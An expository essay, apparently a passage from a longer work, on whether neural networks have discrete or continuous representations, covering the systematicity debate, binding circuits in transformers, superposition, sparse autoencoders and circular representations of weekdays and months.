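Fodor and Brian McLaughlin soon replied in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991) that a part we can recover from a vector needn't cause anything. The Classical machine can't write "A and B" without writing "A", and its rule acts on that "A". In the example with overlapping roles, the network holds the numbers 1.4, −0.8, 2.2 and 1.6, and neither column of the grid is Ann. If the network's operations act only on those four numbers, Ann may be present only for an observer who knows the roles. Similarly, we can write 12 as 5 + 7, but a calculator that stores 12 doesn't thereby store a 5.

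As Hadley describes it, their argument also relies on a general principle of "nomological necessity", or necessity by law. The theory should explain why a mind that can think either "Ann helps Bo" or "Bo helps Ann" must be able to think the other, so showing that a network *can* represent both isn't enough. Hadley doubts that, if this analysis is right, any network of the time would do better than Smolensky's.

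That demand is also hard for a symbol system to meet. A programmer could write a grammar that allows "Ann" only as the helper, and the system would have constituents without being systematic. Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation works because they assume that "John" and "the girl" belong to the same grammatical category. Why a mind has such general categories needs a further explanation, such as learning or evolution, and training could likewise explain why a network has them.

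The objection about causes is stronger, because recovering parts is so easy. We could also divide the grid with overlapping roles into the fillers (1.4, 2.2) and (−0.8, 1.6), with the roles (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the sum would be exactly the same. We can't tell from the numbers alone which division is right. But suppose the next layer has learned to read the grid with (1, −0.75). Its output will change when the helper changes and stay the same when only the person helped changes. The helper is then a part that later processing uses, even though no single number or column contains it. Finding out whether a trained network works this way takes a causal intervention.

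The early debate didn't produce agreement. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument fails, but that their conclusion survives the counterexamples from Smolensky and others. *On being systematically connectionist* lists several networks offered as answers to the challenge, and notes that no major defender of the Classical view had conceded in print.

### How language models keep track of names

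Researchers can now look for active parts in trained transformers by studying binding, which is how a model keeps track of which filler goes with which role. Millière and Buckner review several of these studies in their 2026 survey. In one, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that language models add a "binding ID" vector to the representations of an entity and its attribute, in a part of activation space reserved for this purpose.

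Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Ann lives in Paris and Bo lives in Lyon." A model could add one tag to the vectors for "Ann" and "Paris", and another to the vectors for "Bo" and "Lyon". When asked where Ann lives, it could look for the city with the matching tag. This method takes much less space than a tensor product because the pairs stay at separate positions in the text. To test whether the model uses the tags, a researcher could swap the two cities' tags and see whether the model answers "Lyon".

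Millière and Buckner also describe transformers that learned binding from artificial data. Wu and colleagues (2025) found circuits that use the vector space as addressable memory, where the model can store a value and fetch it later. Tang and colleagues (2025) worked out another transformer's algorithm, in which some attention heads broadcast positions and others retrieve a function's arguments.

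Wang and colleagues (2023) found a similar division of labour in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model (summarised in Boleda, 2025, *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and continuous approaches to language*). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They traced this prediction to three groups of attention heads. One group detects that "John" occurs twice. A second uses this information to stop the third from attending to "John", and the third copies the remaining name.

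The heads in the last group copy whichever name they attend to. This resembles Fodor and Pylyshyn's rule for turning "P and Q" into "P", because the operation doesn't depend on the particular name. But when the researchers disabled these heads, the circuit still worked to some extent because backup heads took over. Merullo and colleagues (2024) found the same circuit in a larger GPT-2 model and found that some of its components also help with a quite different task, naming the colour of an object.

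These findings weaken Fodor and McLaughlin's objection, since they point to vectors and heads that causally affect binding. They don't show that language models are systematic in general, because the evidence comes from specific binding tasks, artificial data and one type of English sentence. The findings may also support the Classical view, because a network whose constituents have causal effects could be implementing a symbol system, as premise 3 allows.

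### Switches in a continuous network

Boleda thinks language models combine the two traditions. They can process language continuously or in a nearly discrete way, and training determines which they do for a given task. Her explanation starts with the nonlinear functions in a network, such as the sigmoid:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A sigmoid's output rises from 0.38 to 0.62 as its input x goes from −0.5 to 0.5, but only from 0.998 to 0.999 as x goes from 6 to 7. The function saturates at both ends, so a unit that receives large positive or negative inputs behaves almost like a switch. Many transformers use other functions in their feed-forward blocks, but the softmax in attention also saturates. When there are only two positions, the attention weight on each is exactly a sigmoid of its score minus the other's.

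Language seems to need both discrete and continuous processing. An English speaker has to choose between "is" and "are", but there is no sharp line between the meanings of "fast" and "swift". Even grammar has unclear cases, since "a group of students" can take either verb.

Boleda's evidence for near-discrete processing comes mostly from grammar. In an older translation network, Anthony Bau and colleagues (2019) changed the activation of one neuron at the word "supported", and the French translation switched from past to present tense. In BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, one attention head links "its" to the noun it belongs with, even with five tokens between them. But most components are less specialized. Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) judged that about 90 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small respond to several unrelated things.

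Boleda counts processing as near-discrete if a small part of the network is causally involved in handling one piece of linguistic information in an interpretable way. She admits that this definition is fuzzy. It also differs from what the sigmoid illustrates, because a neuron could meet it while its effect still varied by degrees. And a switch for tense isn't a constituent that can move between roles. Her best evidence against the old opposition is therefore the circuit for "Mary" and "John", where continuous vectors pass through steps that resemble an algorithm.

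### Lists and trees

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, is more sceptical, accepting that human language needs structured representations but arguing that transformers don't have the right kind. He sorts formats by how much order they impose on their elements. A set has no order, a list has a single order, and a tree can also group some elements under others. He thinks human language needs formats like trees, which he calls supralinear, and that a transformer's residual stream supports at most a linear format, like a list.

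Klein bases this on how a transformer's operations treat order. If a transformer has no attention mask or position information, shuffling its input vectors shuffles its outputs in the same way. Such a network would predict the same next word after "cats eat fish and" as after "fish eat cats and". Developers solve this by adding position information to each vector, but Klein points out that this puts the order into the content of the vectors, while the operations themselves still don't depend on order.

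In models such as GPT, a mask adds a real order by stopping later words from changing earlier vectors, but Klein thinks this makes it harder to build trees. He compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but the model computes the same vector for it in both because the opening words are identical. A parser that builds a tree would go back and attach "fish" differently.

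Klein concedes that a model could build a tree without going back if each later position held the whole structure so far, but he sees no obvious mechanism for this and calls it "a tall order". Tensor products may make it less difficult than he thinks. The vector at "giant" can draw on the vector at "fish", so it could record that "fish" fills the role of a noun without changing the earlier vector. One vector could hold only a limited amount of structure, but people also lose track of sentences with many nested clauses. The mask therefore restricts where a model can store a tree, but this doesn't show that the model can't store one.

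Klein, building on work by Liu and colleagues (2022), suggests instead that transformers succeed by learning shortcuts for computing the states of a large automaton that could produce the texts they were trained on. An automaton is a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and changes state. For example, one might enter state A whenever it reads 0 and state B whenever it reads 1. It needs 100 steps for 100 symbols, but a parallel network can find every state in one step by replacing each 0 with A and each 1 with B. If transformers learn such shortcuts, they would be models of a body of text, not of the way people process language. Klein limits the argument to simple transformers and says he is "not entirely happy" with this draft, though he stands by its general argument.

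### What evidence could settle the dispute

One test is whether models can handle new combinations of familiar elements. Ordinary language models are trained on so much text that researchers can rarely be sure a combination is new to them, so they train transformers on artificial languages and leave some combinations out of the training data. In the 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner distinguish between using known words in familiar structures, which standard transformers do almost perfectly, and handling new structures. Yao and Koller (2022) found that standard transformers failed almost completely at new structures, such as attaching a phrase like "on the bridge" to the subject of a sentence after seeing such phrases attached only to objects.

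This failure may make the problem look worse than it is. Another group argued in 2024 that the models had picked up accidental patterns in the test's notation, such as a link between a structure and its position in the sequence. When these researchers removed the patterns without changing the meanings, standard transformers did much better. Lake and Baroni (2023) instead trained a transformer on many small, randomly generated languages. It learned to work out the rules of a new language from a few examples about as accurately as people do, and it made some of the same mistakes. Critics replied that it still failed on trivial variations, including more repetitions than it had seen in training.

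Even perfect scores wouldn't show how a model succeeds. In their 2024 introduction, Millière and Buckner say the model might implement a symbol system, or it might combine meanings using non-classical constituents. The second possibility would make premise 2 false. They think only evidence about the model's internal workings can tell us which is correct, and they note that philosophers still disagree about what implementing a symbol system requires. The non-classical option has some appeal because, in a continuous space, what a network learns about one vector carries over to its neighbours, and training can adjust the representations themselves gradually.

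A model's errors may show whether it binds names to roles with overlapping vectors or stores each name in its own slot. If the role vectors overlap, the model should confuse Ann with Bo more often when their roles are similar, and moving one role vector closer to another should gradually increase these errors. There is no reason to expect this pattern if each name has its own slot.

An ideal symbol system handles every permitted combination, but people are sometimes unsystematic, and Lake and Baroni's transformer reproduced some human errors. Whether those errors count for or against the network depends on whether the aim is to explain how people think or to match an ideal symbol system.

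## Concepts as separate directions

If a model stores names in overlapping vectors, reading one name back also picks up a little of the others. This interference occurs in any network that has more concepts than dimensions. Many interpretability researchers think networks use overlapping vectors despite the interference because the overlap lets them store more concepts. On this view, a model has a long but finite list of concepts, each with its own direction in activation space, and every activation is a sum of the few directions relevant at that point in the text. This is the linear representation hypothesis, and it is the main reason to think that a network's concepts are discrete items.

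The idea owes much to earlier work on word vectors. If we take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the result is close to "queen", as though one direction led from male to female. But how often this arithmetic works depends heavily on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75 percent of the analogies in some tests but fewer than 30 percent in a larger collection.

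### Three claims in one hypothesis

The hypothesis combines three claims, and each could be false while the others were true:

1. Activations are sums of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength.
2. Only a few of these directions are active at once.
3. Each direction has one meaning, whatever its strength and whatever else is active.

The first claim means very little by itself, because any activation of 2,880 numbers is a sum of 2,880 directions, one for each entry. It becomes interesting only if a few directions are enough and those directions mean something. The second claim would fail if a typical activation needed thousands of directions from the list, and the third would fail if the same direction meant France at low strength and bread at high strength.

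The word "linear" covers several ideas. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, stretching activation space along one axis would change the angles between directions, so a claim that two concepts have perpendicular directions might no longer hold. Claims about which concepts a linear probe can read would still hold, because a probe with adjusted weights could read every concept it read before.

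### Three concepts in two dimensions

A very small example shows how superposition works. Suppose a layer has only two numbers per activation but needs to store three concepts: France, music and rain. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

France = (1, 0), music = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each direction has length one, so the dot product of any two is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. The next step reads a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. A rectifier, or ReLU, then replaces any negative result with zero.

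| Active concepts | Activation | Readings (France, music, rain) | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| France and music | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active concept, the interference is negative and the rectifier removes all of it. With two active, each concept's reading falls from 1 to 0.5, so a component that reads only the France direction gets the same value whether France is fully active alongside music or half active alone. With all three active, the directions cancel to zero.

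The extra storage is therefore useful only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. If each of the three concepts appears independently in 1 percent of texts, two or more appear together in about 0.03 percent of texts. If each appears independently in half of all texts, two or more appear together in 50 percent.

Concepts interfere with each other less in spaces with more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of 2,880 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.019, positive or negative. If 50 other concepts are active at strength one, their interference partly cancels and typically comes to about 0.13. A component could ignore that by responding only above a threshold. With 10,000 active, the interference would be about 1.9, nearly twice the signal from a concept active at strength one.

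*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing concepts as directions from being able to read them with linear operations. Even if a model has to do both, the number of concepts it can store may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a shortage of dimensions is a weak objection to the hypothesis. But the abundance of nearly perpendicular directions also weakens some of the evidence for it. Park and colleagues reported in 2024 that directions for independent concepts were perpendicular under a suitable measure of angle, but other researchers then pointed out that random directions are nearly perpendicular under that measure too.

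### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions that a network has stored in superposition. It processes each activation z as follows:

1. The encoder gives every dictionary entry a score, wᵢ · z + cᵢ, where the vector wᵢ and the number cᵢ are learned.
2. A sparsity rule turns the scores into strengths h. The standard version uses a rectifier. A top-k version keeps only the k largest scores, for example 64, and sets the rest to zero.
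3. The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector, which gives the reconstruction ẑ.
4. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce a loss.

For the standard version, the loss is

loss = |z − ẑ|² + λ(h₁ + … + hₘ)

Here λ sets how much each unit of strength adds to the loss. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) presents this loss alongside the top-k loss, which needs only the first term because the top-k rule limits the number of active entries. Training normally keeps the dictionary directions at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could avoid the penalty by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

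An autoencoder with a perfect dictionary can still make mistakes about which entries are active. Suppose an autoencoder has the right three directions for the toy layer, uses them in both its encoder and its decoder, and has λ = 0.1 and no constants. An activation with France at strength 2 and music at strength 1 is (1.5, 0.87). The scores are 1.5 for France, 0 for music and −1.5 for rain, so the reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which omits music. The squared error is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.15, which gives a loss of 0.90. The correct strengths would have given no error and a penalty of 0.30. Different encoder weights could get this pair right, but the same weights would give the wrong strength for France when it occurs with rain.

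The dictionary is a discrete set of entries, but each entry can be active to varying degrees. An entry for France could be slightly active in a text that mentions Paris once and strongly active in a history of the French Revolution. If the response of later layers also varies by degree, the choice of direction works like a symbol and the strength along it like a continuous measurement.

### What happens as the dictionary grows

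The researcher chooses the number of entries in a dictionary. If a model had a fixed stock of concepts, large enough dictionaries should converge on it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. They tested whether larger dictionaries approach such a set.

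Earlier research had found feature splitting. One small dictionary had a single entry for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, while a larger dictionary had three, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. This splitting could simply mean that the small dictionary was too coarse.

Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, all trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. They inserted entries from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measured how the reconstruction error changed. Entries that lowered the error added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while entries that raised it duplicated information already there. The larger dictionaries contained both kinds, so the smaller ones were incomplete. But some of the duplicating entries resembled several entries in the smaller dictionary, which suggests that they were combinations of those entries.

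The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. Suppose a network has perpendicular directions of length one for "blue" and "square". Representing a blue square with two entries takes a total strength of 2. A single "blue square" entry, pointing halfway between them, takes a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both give the same reconstruction, so the combined entry has the lower loss. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may contain nine combined entries instead of six simpler ones, and would then match the network's own directions less closely.

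Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary's directions to check whether some were combinations of simpler ones. It broke an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. This shows that the entry overlaps with simpler ones, but the model may never treat them as parts of Einstein.

A related problem, feature absorption, affects general concepts. Suppose one entry responds to words beginning with L and another to "lion". Activating both for "lion" incurs a larger penalty, so training may switch the general entry off and include its contribution in the "lion" direction. Zhang and colleagues define absorption as the entry for a broad concept staying inactive on part of a narrower concept that falls under it. A researcher who labelled the entry "begins with L" would have no reason to expect it to stay inactive on "lion".

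### Different runs, different dictionaries

A dictionary also depends on the random numbers that training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in these numbers. They matched the entries one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors after scaling each to length one.) For dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30 percent of the entries were shared. For a smaller model, Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 percent. Even with nine runs on that model, about 35 percent of the entries in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any other, and some of these had sensible interpretations.

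Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied the entries that fail to reappear from one training run to another. They trained 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. About 52 percent of the entries reappeared in at least 95 percent of the other runs, while about 10 percent reappeared in 5 percent or fewer. Deleting stable entries harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries responded more often to surface details such as word fragments and punctuation.

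The unstable directions were different in each run, but together they covered much the same region of activation space. This is possible because different sets of directions can describe the same region equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 80 directions were spread through a 32-dimensional space and 20 more lay in a single plane. The runs nearly always recovered the 80, but they recovered those in the plane only about 25 percent of the time. The researchers don't claim that every unstable direction in a real model arises this way. Where one does, the run has divided a shared region in one of many possible ways, and we have no reason to think that the network itself divides it the same way.

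The results also depend on the sparsity rule, as three of their autoencoders with similar numbers of active entries show:

| Sparsity rule | Active entries | Variance explained | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strengths | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each entry (JumpReLU) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

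Explained variance is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the total variance of the activations. The penalty gives the most consistent dictionaries but the least accurate reconstructions, so agreement between runs can't be the only measure of a good dictionary. Agreement is still informative, because the stable entries mostly disappeared when Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. Automatic tests of whether the entries had clear meanings could still give high scores, so those tests alone wouldn't have revealed a problem.

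### What reconstruction and steering can establish

Researchers can't normally check a dictionary against a model's true directions, because nobody knows what those are. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) therefore created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Some directions were much more common than others, as seems to happen in real models. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, and the fourth, the top-k type, recovered 43 percent. All four found mainly the most common directions.

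When all directions were equally common, the top-k autoencoder recovered 99.9 percent of them, while the other three still recovered almost none. A failure to find directions can therefore be due to the method, even when the data consist entirely of directions.

On Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, an autoencoder with 160 active entries left 15 percent of the variance unexplained. This remainder could be harmless noise, but it could also contain rare concepts or structures that don't fit a short sum of directions. Experiments by Leask and colleagues suggest that missing concepts cause part of the error, at least in small dictionaries.

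Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders whose dictionary directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. These explained 79 percent of the variance and had almost as many entries with clear meanings as ordinary autoencoders. On a test of causal editing, they scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.72 for ordinary autoencoders. In this test, researchers replace some of the strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still has Parisians speaking French.

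This is a serious problem for the benchmarks, though "near random" needs some qualification. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a direction that was initially perpendicular to it, so training could still change the directions somewhat. When the directions stayed fixed at random values, explained variance fell to 58 percent and editing scores fell to about 0.6. Learning the directions clearly helps, but a successful edit doesn't show that the dictionary's entries are the model's own concepts.

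Steering, which means adding a direction to an activation or strengthening an entry, gives better evidence about single concepts. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found an entry for the Golden Gate Bridge in the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model, and strengthening it made the model write about the bridge. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists similar results for sentiment, political perspective and refusing requests. Steering tends to have the strongest effects in the middle layers, although the mathematical arguments for linear representation apply to the last layer.

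A direction that changes the output when we add it to the activations may have other meanings that the experiment didn't look for. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that it is "almost certainly false" that *all* concepts have universal, cleanly separated directions in transformer language models. It also finds plenty of evidence that directions approximate some concepts, often with effects that increase steadily over a useful range of steering strengths.

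### Different meanings at different strengths

A neuron can also carry different information at different activation levels. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons that respond strongly to one concept consistently respond to others as well. For each concept, a neuron's activations formed a roughly bell-shaped distribution, and the distributions for different concepts overlapped very little.

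*Neurons Speak in Ranges* describes a method that gives each concept a range of activation values in a neuron. The range is centred on the neuron's mean activation for that concept, and its width depends on the standard deviation. Suppose a neuron averages 2 for texts about sport and 4 for texts about law, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases. Ranges of two standard deviations either side would run from 1.4 to 2.6 for sport and from 3.4 to 4.6 for law. Changing the neuron only when its value fell within the target concept's range did much less damage to other concepts than switching the neuron off. Part of that advantage is unsurprising, since a narrower intervention changes the model on fewer inputs.

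These findings are evidence against the idea that each neuron represents one concept, but they are compatible with feature directions. If the direction for sport has an entry of 2 at this neuron and the direction for law has an entry of 4, the neuron will show this pattern. A stronger test would be to move an activation along a single feature direction from one range to another while keeping everything else the same. If the output changed from one subject to another, the third claim of the hypothesis would be false for that direction.

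### Codebooks and regions

A network with codebook features makes its activations discrete by adding a step that replaces each one with the closest vector from a finite learned list, or with the sum of a few close ones. If the list contains only (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activations (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.1) both become (1, 0), and later layers can't respond to the difference between them.

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a codebook doesn't let the strength of each vector vary. It can still produce many states, since choosing 2 vectors from 1,000 gives 499,500 combinations. A codebook network that performs well shows that discrete internal states are sufficient for the task, but not that an ordinary network has them, because the codebook imposes them.

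Black, Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture proposed the polytope view because directions alone don't describe the nonlinear effect of a network's rectifiers. Each rectified neuron divides its input space into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together, the neurons cut the space into regions called polytopes. Within each region, the network multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

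Suppose a layer has two neurons, which turn an input (x, y) into ReLU(x) and ReLU(y − 1). The neurons divide the input space into four regions, one for each combination of neurons being on or off. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (3, 3) point in the same direction, but the layer turns them into (0.5, 0) and (3, 2), which point in different directions. Scaling up an activation can therefore change which concepts the next layer represents. Black and colleagues conclude that a direction needs something like a range of validity, outside which its meaning may change.

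One study found that clusters of nearby activations in an image classifier and in GPT-2 mostly had a single meaning, such as DNA sequences. Clustering the activations by their on-off patterns alone also grouped similar meanings together. But directions extracted with a standard statistical method kept largely the same meaning across many regions, so the results support a modified version of the direction view.

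The regions are also less discrete than they first appear. As y rises past 1 in the example, the second output starts to increase from zero without jumping. The network usually applies similar transformations in neighbouring regions, and the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so Black and colleagues suggest that a concept corresponds to a group of nearby regions. The boundaries between these groups may be gradual. The description is also exact only for networks that use rectifiers or similar functions, and GPT-2 uses a smooth function instead.

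### The strong feature hypothesis and its critics

According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network computes only by operating on feature directions, and people can understand the meaning of each direction on its own. If this were true, a large enough dictionary of these directions would completely describe what the model represents. Paulo and Belrose explain that some researchers have hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie.

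One criticism of the claim that all concepts are represented as separate directions is that there are counterexamples, and a single clear one is enough to refute it. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a type of recurrent network can store a token's position in the magnitude of a vector instead of its direction.

Another criticism is that the texts that activate a direction might reveal very little about its purpose. In the GPT-2 circuit that completes the sentence about Mary and John, one group of attention heads sends a signal that stops another group from attending to "John". That signal could have its own direction, but to understand it, a researcher would have to know what the receiving heads do.

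A network could also follow a rule without representing it. A model that writes "big red bus" and never "red big bus" needn't have any activation that means "size comes before colour". Its weights could just make the first order more probable. Philosophers call this kind of knowledge tacit, and a dictionary of activations wouldn't contain it, however large it was.

Defenders can fall back on the weak version, that *some* concepts have directions. The evidence for that is good, but Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that no experiment could refute it, because any concept found to lack a direction could be treated as an exception. They propose testing one concept at a time and specifying the model, layer and set of inputs. A researcher must also say whether the claim is that a linear probe can read the concept or that the model uses it.

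In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but reached 99 percent accuracy at telling whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. A separate study tried to compute the vector for a related object from the vector for a subject, using one matrix and one constant. This worked for relations whose members often appear together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer pairings such as companies and their chief executives.

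A bolder reply is that the network may work only with directions, many of which don't match any human concept. This theory is hard to test, because a dictionary full of unintelligible entries could mean either that the theory is right or that the autoencoder failed. The best evidence against it would be a mechanism that clearly performs a function in the network but that no set of directions describes well.

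Many researchers now defend sparse autoencoders on practical grounds instead. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and using whichever suits the task, and Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as one useful way to divide up activation space. Even an incomplete dictionary is enough for many purposes. For example, researchers can use one to find a model's direction for security flaws in code, then use steering to test what the direction does. But a missing entry for lying is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent lying.

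## Concepts as positions on curves and surfaces

Several language models place the seven days of the week in calendar order around a circle in activation space. This is the best-known counterexample to the idea that every concept has its own direction. The circle is an example of a concept manifold, a curve or surface along which a represented quantity varies. If a network can use every point on such a curve, no finite list can contain all its concepts. But the seven points could also be separate items in a convenient order, so the circular shape alone doesn't show that the representation is continuous.

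### Arithmetic on a circle

Let Monday be day 0 and Sunday day 6, and put day k on a circle of radius 1 at an angle of 2πk/7:

day k = (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

Each day is 51.4 degrees further around the circle than the one before. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Adding days is then a rotation. Saturday is five steps from Monday, so adding two days completes the circle and ends at Monday.

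A path from Monday to Wednesday can follow the arc of the circle or the chord, which is the straight line between them. The arc's midpoint is Tuesday. The chord's midpoint is (0.39, 0.49), which is inside the circle, only 0.62 from the centre.

Suppose instead that the three days have separate, perpendicular directions: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The midpoint between Monday and Wednesday is then (0.5, 0, 0.5), which has no Tuesday component. Researchers can distinguish the two layouts with a causal intervention, replacing the activation with points along the straight line from Monday to Wednesday and recording which day the model outputs. With separate directions, the model should never output Tuesday. On a circle, the line's midpoint lies in the same direction from the centre as Tuesday, so a later layer that reads the angle should still give Tuesday, though from a weaker signal.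 The signal is weaker still for days further apart. The line from Monday to Thursday passes about 0.22 from the centre, where a small error can change the angle a lot.

### When two dimensions belong together

A circle lies in a plane, and a plane has two axes, so a defender of separate directions could say that the circle is just two of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, give a definition that shows when this reply fails. They call a multi-dimensional representation reducible if we can rotate and shift its axes so that it splits into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions:

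- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b).
- The representation is a mixture of two cases that never overlap, and in one of them b is always zero.

The latitude and longitude of places might meet the first condition, and a representation that gives each breed of dog its own axis meets the second. A full circle meets neither. If the horizontal coordinate is 0.62, the vertical one can only be 0.78 or −0.78, so the two aren't independent, and rotating the axes doesn't change this. Seven exact points, one for each day of the week, are a less clear case, because a line through two of them can leave one coordinate at zero for those two days. In practice, Engels and colleagues score the degree to which a set of activations meets each condition.

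To find candidate multidimensional representations, Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped dictionary directions that had high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the result along the axes where it varied most. In GPT-2, this produced circles for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. Among 1,000 groups, these three ranked between 9th and 28th on a combined irreducibility score. Few of the other groups had an obvious interpretation, and Engels and colleagues don't know whether that is because such representations are rare or because their method misses them.

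Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered 8, so having a circle isn't enough to do the arithmetic. For the two larger models, they fitted a probe that mapped the activation at the word "Monday" to a point on the circle. They replaced that point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, and the results suggest that the angle encodes the day.

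### How Llama adds months

Changing the angle changes the answer, but *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds the numbers rather than rotating the circle. For "six months after August", it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February.

Feucht and colleagues showed this by patching activations between two kinds of prompt. When they patched activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". It answered 14 to an ordinary sum when they patched in activations from a question about August. The model uses the same mechanism for months, weekdays, hours and plain addition. This mechanism relies heavily on 28 neurons in one layer, and disabling them reduced accuracy on addition from 95 to 24 percent. At the position where the model gives its answer, the circle of months appears only several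 layers after the sum.

The sum also lies on circles, but with periods of 2, 5, 10 and some larger numbers instead of 12. On the circle with period T, the number n has an angle of 2πn/T. So 14 is four tenths of the way around the circle of period 10, four fifths of the way around the circle of period 5, and at the starting point of the circle of period 2, because it is even. The sums are whole numbers, so they and their ideal positions on each circle are discrete. Yet disabling the two neurons for odd and even numbers moved probability to neighbouring answers, which suggests the model treats nearby sums as similar.

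In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether neater circles would improve the arithmetic. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to move its activations towards ideal circles, without training it on any answers. Accuracy on a hard set of month questions rose from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, about the same as after ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied only the improved positions on the circles into the original model, accuracy was just 37.3 percent. The training must therefore have changed something else that the model needs.

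### Between Monday and Tuesday

The circle would be a continuous representation if the points between the days also represented something. Engels and colleagues looked for evidence of this in Mistral. Activations for the days usually clustered at seven points with nothing in between, but more specific phrases shifted them slightly. For example, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. The circle may therefore represent time.

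Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, averaged Llama 3.1 8B's activations for each day of the week and fitted a smooth curve through the seven averages. They then moved activations either along this curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours. These jumps wouldn't occur if the days lay on a flat circle and the answers depended only on the angle, so the days probably also differ in other dimensions.

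The smooth result on the curve is weaker evidence than it seems. The curve goes through Tuesday's average activation because the researchers drew it that way, and an activation close to that average should make the model answer "Tuesday" under either theory. Their reverse experiment is more informative. They chose a gradual path through the model's output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it. These activations followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 against 0.42. (R² is the share of variation that a fit accounts for.)

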